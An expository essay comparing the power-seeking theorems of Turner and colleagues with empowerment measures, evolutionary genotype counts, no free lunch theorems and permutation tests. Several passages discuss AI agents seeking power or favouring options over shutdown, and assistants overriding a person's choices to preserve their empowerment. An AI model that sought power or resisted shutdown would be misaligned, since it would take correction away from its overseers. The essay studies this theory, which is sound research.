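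Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in a simulated grid world, where an agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. Its sensor reports its position. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. They then added a box:

- When the box was fixed, it blocked some routes, and empowerment near it fell to as little as 5.86 bits (58 cells).
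- When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent could bring about roughly 220 combinations of its own position and the box's.
- When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

The formula was the same in all three cases, and nobody had to tell the agent that boxes matter. The third case also shows that empowerment depends on what the agent perceives. If Pac-Man couldn't tell the two fruits apart, he would have 0 bits at the junction, even if one fruit were worth far more to him.

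Klyubin and colleagues also suggested adding a predator to the model by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead. A dead agent then has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids being eaten. Most permuted goals favour avoiding the ghost for much the same reason, but this argument appeared 16 years before the 2021 theorem.

### Bits and votes

For simple menus, empowerment, POWER (the average best reward obtainable from a state) and the orbit count all depend on the number of endings the agent can choose from:

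| Endings to choose from | Empowerment | POWER | Votes against one other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 | 2 to 1 |
| 500 | 9.0 bits | 0.998 | 500 to 1 |

The POWER column assumes independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the last column assumes that no two endings have the same reward. When two menus share no endings, their empowerments differ by the logarithm of the vote ratio, so a 1-bit advantage corresponds to a vote ratio of 2 to 1.

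However, we need the argument about permuted goals to know this, because empowerment is defined without goals and so doesn't measure what share of them favours a choice. For example, when Pac-Man's reward depends only on whether he is alive or dead, as many permuted goals favour left as right, but empowerment is still 1 bit higher at the junction than at the ghost.

An agent that maximises empowerment also behaves differently from one that pursues a goal. An optimal Pac-Man goes to the junction only because his favourite ending is beyond it. If he maximised empowerment instead and could wait at the junction, he would stay there and never eat anything, because he would have more empowerment there than at either fruit. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of agent to a hiker who climbs to a peak where many trails begin, and stays there.

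### The comparison in the 2021 paper

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is a better measure than empowerment for MDPs. One objection is that the user has to choose empowerment's horizon n, which does not reflect how patient the agent is. In one of their environments, empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd. A simple case with this property is an agent at a crossroads that must repeatedly visit one of two shops and come straight back. After an odd number of steps it could be in either shop, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be at the crossroads, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore does not converge as n grows, whereas the POWER of the crossroads approaches 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

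They also object that empowerment accounts for only a single moment. They compare two environments in which the agent passes through a black state and ends up in a red one. In the first, the choice of black state determines the red state. In the second, the agent can choose the red state independently. With two states of each colour, empowerment is 1 bit in both environments at every horizon. Suppose the left black state and the right red state each carry a reward. The agent can collect both rewards only in the second environment. For most distributions over reward functions, POWER is at least as high in the second environment as in the first, and with independent, identically distributed rewards it is strictly higher.

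Turner and colleagues accept that a different definition of empowerment could handle these cases, for example by measuring the effect of actions on the agent's whole path. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already mentioned replacing the single sensor reading with the sequence of readings in their companion paper *Empowerment* (2005). Empowerment is then 1 bit in the first environment, which has two possible paths, and 2 bits in the second, which has four. Ji and colleagues also remove the fixed horizon by using the agent's state at a random time that depends on the discount rate. The appendix identifies real faults in the simplest version of empowerment, but they are easier to fix than its lack of goals.

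### Does empowerment lead to reward?

Salge, Glackin and Polani conjectured in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) that empowerment-maximising agents would behave in ways that help with many goals. Since 2024, several papers have proved versions of this conjecture, and each proof requires a probability distribution over goals.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, studied AI assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment without working out what the person wants. They assumed that the person's reward function is drawn uniformly from a simplex. Roughly, this means that a fixed total of reward is available and all ways of dividing it among the states are equally likely. They also assumed that the person can eventually reach every state, and chooses better actions with higher probability. If the agents are patient enough, then

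√empowerment ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. Here, empowerment is the information that the person's actual actions carry about later states, added up over time. A high value guarantees at least some reward on average, but not for every goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might try to prevent this.

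Ji and colleagues assumed instead that each state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and, in their main case, the same variance for every state. An agent learns its reward function and then picks the best of a set of skills, which are ways of behaving it learned beforehand. Its average reward is at least about half the information that the choice of skill carries about later states, measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

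This guarantee can be very weak. Suppose a patient agent can move to any state and stay there. With two states, the theorem guarantees an average reward of about 0.3, but the true average is about 0.8. With 500 states, it guarantees about 3, but the true average is about 68.

More empowerment also doesn't always mean more reward, even under this distribution. Ji and colleagues compare a state with two reliable options to a state with three less reliable ones. For example, one machine has two buttons, each of which always delivers its own prize. Another has three buttons, each of which delivers its own prize with probability 0.8 and each of the other two prizes with probability 0.1. The first machine gives 1 bit of empowerment and the second 0.66 bits. But if the values of the prizes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best button is worth 0.667 on average on the first machine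 and 0.675 on the second. The second machine therefore has higher POWER despite its lower empowerment.

The orbit count does not consistently favour either machine. If one of the five prizes is worth 1 and the rest nothing, the second machine wins in three of the five possible arrangements. If two prizes are worth 1, the first machine wins in seven of the ten.

Ji and colleagues also prove that the link between empowerment and reward can fail completely if rewards vary much more in some states than in others. It can also fail in continuous worlds, where an agent might be able to reach thousands of distinguishable positions all within a millimetre of one another. The agent then has high empowerment, but if similar positions have similar rewards, it gains almost nothing by choosing among them.

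In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) considered agents whose goal is to reach a particular state. Their main results assume that every state is equally likely to be the goal, although an appendix relaxes this. They prove lower and upper bounds on the information that the agent's later state carries about its goal. For example, suppose there are four states, the agent must be in the right one at a fixed time, and its average success rate is one half. The later state then carries between 0.21 bits and 1 bit of information about the goal. It carries 0.21 bits if the agent's mistakes are spread evenly over the other three states, and 1 bit if the agent treats the goals in pairs and always goes to the same member of each pair.

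This distribution corresponds exactly to an orbit. Permuting a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest produces the goals of reaching each state, and each goal has the same probability. However, Modirshanechi and colleagues average the agent's success over these goals and don't count how many favour each choice.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the clearest example of high empowerment without success. A person has one of four equally likely goals and three steps to achieve it. A robot can let the person operate either a board of seven switches, which have nothing to do with the goals, or the controls that achieve them. With the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits. With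 the useful controls there are only 13 paths, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board and make all four goals impossible.

This is consistent with the other theorems because the distributions over goals differ. The simplex, the equal-variance normal distribution and the uniform choice of a goal state are exchangeable priors, which give every permuted version of a goal the same probability. In the switch example, the four goals are equally likely, but none involves the position of a switch, so the set of goals is not closed under permutation of the states. In these results, empowerment is linked to success when the distribution over goals is symmetric across states, and the link can fail otherwise. The theorems about permuted goals have the same limitation.

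### Counting genotypes

Turner and colleagues mention convergent evolution as a parallel, but an argument from research on how genes produce physical forms looks more like the orbit count. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of bases that folds into a shape. The sequence of bases is its genotype, and the shape is its phenotype. Many sequences fold into the same shape, but some shapes have far more sequences than others. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace of All Possible Shapes* (2021) reports that for chains of 20 bases, the most common shape has about 10 billion times as many sequences as the rarest. For chains of 100 bases, the estimated ratio is more than 10⁵⁰.

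In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) studied how this imbalance affects evolution. They combined the Wright–Fisher model with two ways of assigning phenotypes to genotypes, one random and one based on RNA folding. In the Wright–Fisher model, a population has a fixed size and each generation replaces the one before. Fitter individuals are more likely to leave copies of themselves, and the copies sometimes contain mutations.

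In both cases, the chance that a mutation produces a given phenotype is roughly proportional to that phenotype's share of all genotypes, so the average time until it first appears is roughly inversely proportional to that share. If one new mutant is born in each generation, a phenotype with 10% of the genotypes appears after about 10 generations on average, and one with 0.001% after about 100,000. Natural selection acts only on phenotypes that have already appeared, so a common phenotype that is slightly fitter than the current one can take over long before a rare but much fitter one appears.

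Some evidence suggests that this happens in nature. A 2019 review, *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, describes a study that drew RNA sequences of 126 bases at random. The resulting shapes closely matched natural ones in features such as the number of stems, although the sampling involved no selection. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in models of RNA, proteins and self-assembling tiles. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs* (2024) examines it in a computer program that draws insect-like figures from a few numerical "genes".

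The argument resembles the 2022 extension more than the 2021 theorem. A genotype determines an outcome, like the parameter of a retargetable procedure, and outcomes that more genotypes produce occur more often. But genotypes are not goals. The nearest thing to a goal in the model is fitness, and the main finding is that a common form can win over a fitter but rarer one. In the 2021 theorem, by contrast, the agent always gets the best outcome available under its goal.

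The two counts also have different justifications. The power-seeking theorems give every goal in an orbit equal weight, but this is not a claim about which goals are likely. Schaper and Louis have a physical reason for counting genotypes, because mutation produces new ones at random and the common phenotypes therefore appear first. They get their numbers from the way sequences map to shapes, and they don't need a permutation that turns each sequence for a rare shape into a sequence for a common one.

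Finally, several routes to the same outcome count separately in evolution but not in the power-seeking theorems. Suppose a million buttons deliver a cherry and one button delivers an apple. An optimal agent has two options, and in every orbit the cherry and the apple are each optimal for the same number of reward functions. Empowerment is also 1 bit. But a process that presses buttons at random will almost always produce a cherry. Counting buttons therefore seems a better guide to what agents will do if they have not yet discovered all their options.

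### Comparison on the four features

| | Klyubin and colleagues | Theorems linking empowerment to reward | Schaper and Louis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies the goal, with the situation fixed | No | Yes | No |
| Needs no distribution over goals | Yes, as it has no goals | No | Yes, but it needs random mutation |
| Pairs permuted goals | No | No | No |
| Concludes how agents choose | Only if they maximise empowerment | No, only how well they do on average | No, only which forms evolve |

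The theorems in the middle column date from 2024 or later, so they cannot be precedents for the 2021 paper. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do permute goals, but their proof needs a quantity that stays the same under the permutation, whereas the 2021 proof needs a preference that reverses. In their example, a device with two goals does what the user wants 90% of the time. They then swap its controls so that pursuing either goal can only achieve the other. The user's success rate falls to zero, but an observer still learns 0.9 bits about the user's goal, as before.

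## Optimisation theory: the no free lunch theorems

Optimisation theorists were permuting goals more than twenty years before Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, and were also interested in what stays the same. Their no free lunch theorems show that all methods of searching for the best of many options do equally well when averaged over all possible goals. Sharper versions average over orbits, which probably makes them closer in method to the power-seeking theorems than anything in economics or artificial life. But the power-seeking theorems differ in their result, since they show that most goals in an orbit favour one side.

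### Why all search methods tie

The original theorem is about an objective function that gives each point in a finite set one of finitely many values. The searcher does not know the function. It evaluates one point at a time, uses all the results so far to pick the next, and never evaluates the same point twice. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, judge a method only by the sequence of values it finds, not by its computing time. The measure could be the best value after ten evaluations, or the number of evaluations before the method finds the best point.

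They proved that for any two methods a and b, any number of evaluations m and any sequence of values,

sum over all functions f of P(sequence | f, m, a) = sum over all functions f of P(sequence | f, m, b).

Every measure of performance therefore has the same average for both methods. Averaged over all functions, a method that climbs uphill finds high points no sooner than one that goes downhill. If a method beats random search on some functions, it must do worse on average on the rest.

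A case with three points and two possible values, 0 and 1, shows why. There are eight functions, and a method that evaluates all three points turns each one into a sequence of three values. If two functions produce the same sequence, the method starts at the same point, gets the same value, moves to the same second point, and so on, so the functions must be identical. There are also eight possible sequences, so each appears exactly once, whatever the method. Changing the method only changes which function produces which sequence.

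### Closed sets and orbits

Nobody needs a method that works on all possible functions, so later theorists asked for which smaller sets all methods still perform equally well on average. Wolpert and Macready had already noted in passing that the theorem still holds if we rank the costs and average only over permutations of that ranking. Their result, which averages over a single orbit, preceded the 2021 theorem by 24 years.

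Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, if every function in a set is equally likely, all search methods perform equally on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation. *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) gives a proof that doesn't use probabilities. Suppose method *a* produces some sequence of values on a function *f*. Method *b* produces the same sequence on exactly one function, *h*. Both methods eventually evaluate every point, so *h* has the same values as *f*, possibly at different points, and is therefore a permutation of *f*. If the set contains *f* and is closed under permutation, it also contains *h*. So *b* produces every sequence on the set that *a* does, and vice versa.

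If the set isn't closed, some two methods will differ on some measure. For example, suppose one of three points, A, B and C, is worth 1 and the others 0, and we know that the point worth 1 is A or B. A method that evaluates the points in the order A-B-C needs 1.5 evaluations on average to find it, and one that uses the order C-B-A needs 2.5.

Rowe and colleagues objected that the use of probability in earlier versions of the theorems obscured a simple symmetry. Their version also covers infinite sets of points and values, where other researchers had concluded that the probabilistic theorem fails. The 2021 definition of "most" has a similar advantage.

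Functions in a real application are rarely all equally likely. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, call the set of all permuted versions of a function its "permutation orbit". They proved that all methods perform equally well under a probability distribution if and only if functions in the same orbit have the same probability. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) reports that Streeter, English and others proved the theorem independently. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls distributions that meet this condition "block uniform" and treats the theorems of 1997 and 2001 as special cases. In the terms used for power-seeking, these distributions are exchangeable priors.

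The proof that such a distribution is sufficient treats each orbit separately. Every function in an orbit has the same probability, so the 2001 theorem applies to that orbit, and summing over the orbits keeps the average performance of all search methods equal. To show that the condition is also necessary, Igel and Toussaint take two functions in the same orbit with different probabilities, p and q. They choose two fixed search orders such that one produces a particular sequence only on the first function and the other produces it only on the second. A measure that assigns 1 to this sequence and 0 to every other then has an average of p for the first search order and q for the second.

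More ordinary measures can differ too. Suppose we assign a 60% probability to the 1 being at point 1, 30% to point 2, and 10% to point 3. The order 1-2-3 then takes 1.5 evaluations on average to find the 1, and the order 3-2-1 takes 2.5.

### The same orbit as a search and as a choice

The three functions that take the value 1 at exactly one point form one orbit, and the table uses them for two problems. The first is to find that point by evaluating points in a fixed order. In the second, the agent already knows which point has the value 1 and chooses between an option set containing only point 1 and one containing points 2 and 3.

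| Location of the 1 | Evaluations in order 1-2-3 | Evaluations in order 2-3-1 | Better option set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1 | 3 | {1} |
| Point 2 | 2 | 1 | {2, 3} |
| Point 3 | 3 | 2 | {2, 3} |
| Result | 2 on average | 2 on average | {2, 3}, by two to one |

Every other search method also takes two evaluations on average. Igel and Toussaint give a general formula for the average time to find a desirable point:

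(number of points + 1) / (number of desirable points + 1),

which is 4/2 = 2 here. If two of the three points were worth 1, it would be 4/3.

All search methods tie because they cover points at the same rate. After one evaluation, any method has found the 1 for one of the three functions, and after two evaluations it has found it for two. The choice favours {2, 3} over {1} because {2, 3} covers two points and {1} covers only one. The search problem would likewise favour one method if it could evaluate two points and the other only one. Permuting the functions treats all points alike, so the result in this example depends on how many points each side covers.

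The two problems also differ in what the agent knows. If Pac-Man did not know which of the three endings was worth 1 and could try only one, he would succeed for one function in three whichever way he went. The second fruit would not help him, because he could not tell which fruit to pick. More options help an agent only if it knows what it wants or can find out in time.

### Equal averages and unequal votes

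Two methods can tie on average even when one is faster on more functions. In the table, the order 2-3-1 is faster for two functions and the order 1-2-3 for only one. The averages are equal because 1-2-3 is faster by two evaluations on its one function, while 2-3-1 is faster by one evaluation on each of its two.

The abstract of Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* (1995) is a little carelessly worded on this point. It states that if method A beats method B on some functions, then "loosely speaking" there must be exactly as many other functions on which B beats A. By 1997 they had explicitly described the exception, in which one method beats another badly on a few functions and loses to it slightly on many more. They called such differences "head-to-head minimax distinctions" and reported that very little was known about them.

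The distinction matters here because the power-seeking theorems rely on counting votes. If the aim is to find the highest value quickly, most functions favour the order 2-3-1 over 1-2-3. This holds in every orbit of functions on three points, since the vote is two to one when a single point has the highest value and even otherwise. Similarly, most functions favour 3-1-2 over 2-3-1, and 1-2-3 over 3-1-2. The three orders therefore beat each other in a cycle, like the outcomes of the three-setting machine that is retargetable from each outcome to another.

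A majority within every orbit can therefore favour one side even when neither side has an advantage on average. The choice between {1} and {2, 3} is more favourable to the power-seeking theorems, because the average favours the same set as the majority. The best available value averages 1/3 in {1} and 2/3 in {2, 3}.

*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) uses two-valued functions to compare search methods that differ only in their order of evaluation. It examines when the equal-weight average stops reflecting benchmark results.

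### How rare closed sets are

Igel and Toussaint's main objection to applying the theorems is that almost no set of functions meets their condition. They prove this in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* by counting. A closed set must contain either all of an orbit or none of it, so choosing a closed set means choosing which orbits to include. Two functions belong to the same orbit exactly when they have each value equally often. With p points and v values, this gives

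number of orbits = C(p + v − 1, p),

number of non-empty closed sets = 2^(number of orbits) − 1,

number of all non-empty sets = 2^(v^p) − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

With three points and the values 0 and 1, there are four orbits, one for each possible number of 1s. So 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 nonempty sets of functions are closed, or about 6%. With four points, 31 of 65,535 are closed, and with eight points the fraction is about 4 in 10⁷⁵. A probability distribution chosen at random meets the 2004 condition with probability zero.

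Nobody chooses sets of problems at random, so despite this counting, the closed sets could be the ones that matter in practice. Igel and Toussaint therefore add an argument about structure. In most applications only some points are neighbours, and neighbouring points have fairly similar values, a structure that permutations do not preserve.

For example, suppose three towns lie along a road and have temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees in some order. If neighbouring towns never differ by more than 10 degrees, only two of the six orders are possible: 10, 20, 30 and 30, 20, 10. The middle town is never the hottest, so someone looking for the hottest town should try one end and then the other. This takes 1.5 evaluations on average, compared with 2.5 if they start in the middle. More generally, Igel and Toussaint prove that a set is not closed if its functions can never put their most extreme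 values next to each other, or if they can never have as many separate local minima as their values would allow.

If a set of functions isn't closed under permutation, one method can do better than the others, but we can't tell which one from that fact alone. Wolpert and Macready had already argued in 1997 that the existence of structure is no reason to prefer a particular method, because one has to know the structure and build it into the method. They also pointed out that the methods tie again if we average over all probability distributions instead of over all functions.

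### Does the objection apply to reward functions?

Igel and Toussaint's argument about neighbours also applies to the assumption that realistic goals form a set closed under permutation. If we treat similar states as neighbours, it explains why this assumption is unrealistic, as Turner has conceded. Their formula assumes a finite list of possible values, whereas rewards can be any real number, but a closed set must still contain every rearrangement of each goal in it. If it contains one goal that gives different rewards to ten states, it must also contain the other 3,628,799 arrangements of those rewards.

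But the power-seeking theorems require much less of a set of goals than the no free lunch theorems do. All search methods tie only if the set is perfectly symmetric, so a single missing function can break the tie, while the power-seeking theorems establish only a majority, which can remain even when many functions are missing.

We can check this for the 255 sets of functions on three points. Of the eight functions, only the one with a single 1 at point 1 strictly favours {1} over {2, 3}. The other two functions in its orbit favour {2, 3}. The claim that most goals favour {2, 3}, in the sense of the 2022 paper, fails only for the 32 sets that contain the first function and neither of the other two. In the remaining 223 sets, or 87%, at least as many functions favour {2, 3} as favour {1} in every orbit, although in 47 of these sets the numbers are equal in every orbit. All search methods tie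 on only 15 of the 255 sets.

The same is true of probabilities. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the 1 is at each point. The search methods tie only if all three are 1/3. The larger option set is at least as likely to contain the 1 whenever p₁ is at most 1/2, which is true for three quarters of the possible combinations of probabilities.

These figures show that the conclusion is robust to gaps in the orbit, but not that it is true of real agents. They weight every set of goals equally, as Igel and Toussaint's count does. A designer who wants an AI system to shut down on request might choose one of the 32 exceptional sets.

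A defender of the power-seeking theorems could reply that an orbit statement does not assume that real goals are spread evenly over the orbit. The belief with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% breaks the tie between search methods, and it also favours {1} over {2, 3}. But four of the six orderings of the three percentages favour {2, 3}, so the orbit statement still holds.

This seems right as a defence of the theorem, but a prediction about an agent still depends on whether its actual goal is one of the exceptions. Turner and colleagues suggest that even designers who are trying to specify good goals may find it hard to specify ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking. Counting permutations cannot establish this, because it is a claim about designers' abilities.

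Wolpert and Macready's point about structure is relevant to both sides. A critic who shows that real goals are not evenly spread over an orbit has not yet shown that they favour shutdown, and goals that designers have carefully chosen need not favour what most goals in the orbit favour. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Years of research have produced methods suited to this kind of problem, and their performance on all possible functions is a poor guide to how well they find routes.

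### Whether the power-seeking papers cite this work

Turner and colleagues do not mention no free lunch theorems in their discussion of related work. Turner and Tadepalli do not mention them either, and their reference list includes no works on the subject. The omission is a little surprising, since their 2022 paper defines an "orbit inside Θ" to deal with sets that are not closed under permutation. However, "orbit" and "closed" are standard terms in the mathematics of symmetry, so the shared vocabulary is not evidence that one literature borrowed from the other.

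Readers do not appear to have made the connection in print. Writers on AI safety discuss no free lunch theorems in response to the claim that they make fully general intelligence impossible. AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems* replies that algorithms perform equally well only when averaged over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences.

### The four features in search theory

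| | Wolpert and Macready | Schumacher, Vose and Whitley | Igel and Toussaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies the goal, with the situation fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs no distribution over goals | No, it gives all functions equal weight | Yes, in the version by Rowe and colleagues | No, but any exchangeable prior will do |
| Pairs permuted goals | No, but a remark averages over them | Yes, to match performance | Yes, to match performance |
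| Concludes how agents choose | No | No | No |

The most important similarity is that both proofs use pairing, but they do so differently. The 2021 proof pairs a goal with one that favours the opposite choice, and the same swap of states produces every partner. The search proof pairs a function with one on which a second method finds the same sequence of values as the first method found on the original, and the permutation needed may vary from function to function.

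For example, one method evaluates the points in the fixed order 1-2-3, while a second evaluates point 1 first, then goes to point 2 if the value was 1 and to point 3 if it was 0. On the function with values 0, 1, 0, the second method obtains 0, 0, 1. The fixed order obtains that sequence on the function 0, 0, 1, so the first function's partner is made by moving the 1 from point 2 to point 3. On the function 1, 1, 0, both methods obtain 1, 1, 0, so the function is its own partner and the 0 at point 3 must stay there. No single permutation can both move the value at point 2 to point 3 and leave the value at point 3 in place.

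By 2001, optimisation theorists had a theorem about sets of goals closed under permutation, and by 2004 one about distributions that are constant on each orbit. They used these theorems to compare search methods with equal numbers of evaluations, where symmetry produces a tie. For a result like the 2021 theorem, they would have had to compare option sets of different sizes and count the goals that favour each.

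## Statistics and voting theory: counting permutations without a prior

Igel and Toussaint's condition for search methods to tie is that all functions in an orbit have the same probability. This condition also helps explain what it means to count goals without a prior. A majority in every orbit is equivalent to a majority under every exchangeable prior. Statisticians have used this kind of reasoning since the 1930s to draw conclusions from data without knowing its distribution, and voting theorists have counted permutations since at least the 1950s.

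### Every orbit and every exchangeable prior

Suppose an agent chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, and each goal strictly favours A, strictly favours B or is tied. Two statements about these goals are equivalent:

- Orbit statement: in every orbit, at least as many goals favour B as favour A.
- Probability statement: under every exchangeable prior, a randomly drawn goal is at least as likely to favour B as to favour A.

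To get from the orbit statement to the probability statement, draw a goal R from any exchangeable prior, then shuffle its rewards with a random permutation of the states. Because the prior is exchangeable, the shuffled goal has the same distribution as R. Each member of R's orbit results from equally many permutations, so the shuffled goal is equally likely to be any of them. Therefore

P(goal favours B) = average over R of the share of R's orbit that favours B.

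The same formula holds for A. By the orbit statement, B's share is at least as large as A's for every R, so B's average share is also at least as large as A's. Because of the shuffling, this works even for continuous priors, under which each individual goal has probability zero.

The other direction uses the uniform prior on the orbit of any goal R. This prior is exchangeable, since permutations only rearrange the orbit's members. Under it, the probability of favouring B is the fraction of the orbit's members that favour B, so the probability statement implies that at least as many members favour B as favour A. Since R can be any goal, this holds in every orbit.

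Both directions also hold for the stronger claim that B wins by at least n to 1. The step from orbits to priors also follows from a short lemma by Turner and colleagues about distributions whose orbit has only one member, because these are exactly the exchangeable priors.

Counting within orbits thus avoids a choice between exchangeable priors, but it doesn't cover other priors. Tarsney's condition that permuted goals be equally likely is therefore no stronger, in this respect, than an orbit count. Suppose someone assigns 90% probability to the arrangement with 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, and 2% to each of the other five. Pac-Man then goes left with probability 92%, compared with 33% if all six arrangements are equally likely. More generally, left is more likely than right whenever the first arrangement has more than 37.5% and the other five share the rest equally.

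The result still holds under smaller departures from symmetry. Suppose at least n times as many goals in every orbit favour B as favour A. Then B is at least as likely as A under any prior that never makes one member of an orbit more than n times as likely as another. The larger number of goals favouring B makes up for each having as little as 1/n of the probability of a goal favouring A. In Pac-Man's orbit n = 2, so right is still at least as likely as left if no arrangement is more than twice as likely as any other.

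### Permutation tests

Suppose we measure three plants from each of two fields. Those from the first field are 8, 11 and 13 cm tall, and those from the second are 4, 6 and 9 cm. The plants in the first field look taller, but we have measured only six plants and don't know how plant heights are distributed.

A permutation test starts from the hypothesis that the fields do not differ, so that all six heights are independent draws from the same distribution. Whatever that distribution is, these six heights were equally likely to turn up in any order. There are 20 ways to split them between the first and second fields, three to each, and each split has a probability of 1/20. The heights in the first field add up to 32. The only other split that gives the first field at least that much puts 9, 11 and 13 there, for a total of 33. If the fields don't differ, the probability of a total this high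 is therefore 2/20, or 10%. Statisticians call this probability a p-value, and many reject the hypothesis only if the p-value is 5% or less.

The calculation needs only one orbit, the 720 orders of the six heights. Suppose we decide in advance to reject the hypothesis whenever the p-value is at most 10%. Then we reject it for at most 2 of the 20 splits in each orbit. Averaging over orbits, as in the proof above, shows that we wrongly reject it at most 10% of the time under every exchangeable distribution of heights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore treats permutation tests as tests of exchangeability itself.

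The title of Pitman's *Significance Tests Which May be Applied to Samples From any Populations* (1937) describes the advantage of this approach. Pitman's lecture notes, *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, give an example with nine numbers, which can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways. The observed split is the fifth most extreme, so the p-value is 5/126, or about 4%.

Accounts of permutation tests often begin with an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. Fisher prepared eight cups of tea, pouring the milk first in four and the tea first in the other four, and a lady had to pick out the four with the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups. If she couldn't taste the difference, she would choose all four correctly with probability 1/70, or 1.4%, and at least three with probability 17/70, or 24.3%.

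Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, argue that the tea experiment is not strictly a permutation test. Fisher randomized the order of the cups, so the 1/70 probability holds even if the lady prefers certain orders. Fisher's 1936 thought experiment, which compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, is a better match for the two fields. Nobody assigns nationalities at random, so the argument depends on the hypothesis that all 200 heights come from the same distribution. An agent's goal is more like the nationalities than the cups, because designers don't shuffle rewards among states.

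Fisher also analysed an experiment in which Charles Darwin grew 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. Swapping the labels "cross-fertilised" and "self-fertilised" within a pair changes the sign of the difference in height. If the kind of fertilisation makes no difference, all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to label the plants are equally likely. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 of the 15 pairs. Pitman calculates that a result at least this uneven, in either direction, has a probability of 0.74%. He calls this a "closed" test because it uses only the observed plants and assumes nothing about a wider population.

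The maize test contains a swap much like the one in the 2021 proof. Swapping the labels in all 15 pairs turns every labelling in which the cross-fertilised plants are taller overall into one in which the self-fertilised plants are taller by the same amount. Because each label applies to 15 plants, this involution shows only that the two results are equally common among the labellings. Basu regarded one variant of Fisher's test as the forerunner of all nonparametric tests (those that do not assume a particular form of distribution), but concluded that the test was not logically viable.

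The vocabulary is also much the same. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) defines the orbit of a data set as everything the permutations can turn it into. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) cites Hoeffding (1952) for the classical symmetry argument.

That argument requires the permutations to form a group, meaning that one of them changes nothing, each can be undone by one in the set, and applying one after another gives another permutation in the set. We then compare every member of an orbit with the same list, whichever member we observed. Hemerik and Goeman warn against "balanced" permutations, which exchange exactly half of each group and do not meet this requirement. For example, suppose two plants in one field are 7 and 8 cm tall and two in another are 1 and 2 cm. All four splits that exchange one plant from each field give the first field a lower total,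 so the p-value would be zero. But one of the six possible splits puts the two tallest plants in the first field, so the correct p-value is 1/6.

In a permutation test, exchangeability is a hypothesis that the data can refute, and in principle we could test it for goals too. Suppose we could read the goals of ten independently designed agents, and all ten strictly favoured shutdown in a situation where the 2021 theorem applies. If each goal were drawn at random from an exchangeable prior, the probability of this would be at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. That would be good evidence that designers do not choose goals exchangeably.

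### De Finetti and urns

Bruno de Finetti introduced exchangeability in 1931. His best-known theorem about it is that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a probability distribution at random and then drew every member of the sequence from it independently. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are an example.

Some finite exchangeable sequences can't be produced by picking a distribution at random and then drawing from it independently. Suppose the rewards 10, 5 and 0 go to the ghost, the cherry and the apple in random order. These rewards are exchangeable, but no two of them are ever equal. Three independent draws from a distribution over these values would sometimes give the same value twice, even if we picked the distribution at random first.

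Carlier, Friesecke and Vögler (2021) describe the finite case with urns in *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation*. Each urn contains one numbered ball for each member of the sequence, and we draw all the balls without replacement. Every finite exchangeable distribution is equivalent to picking an urn at random and emptying it in this way. They credit the idea to earlier authors and think it has received less attention than it deserves.

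When the objects are goals, each urn is an orbit, and emptying it at random gives the uniform prior on that orbit. The equivalence between the orbit and probability statements is therefore a simple corollary of a known result. If B is at least as likely as A for every urn, then it is also at least as likely for every mixture of urns, and so for every exchangeable prior.

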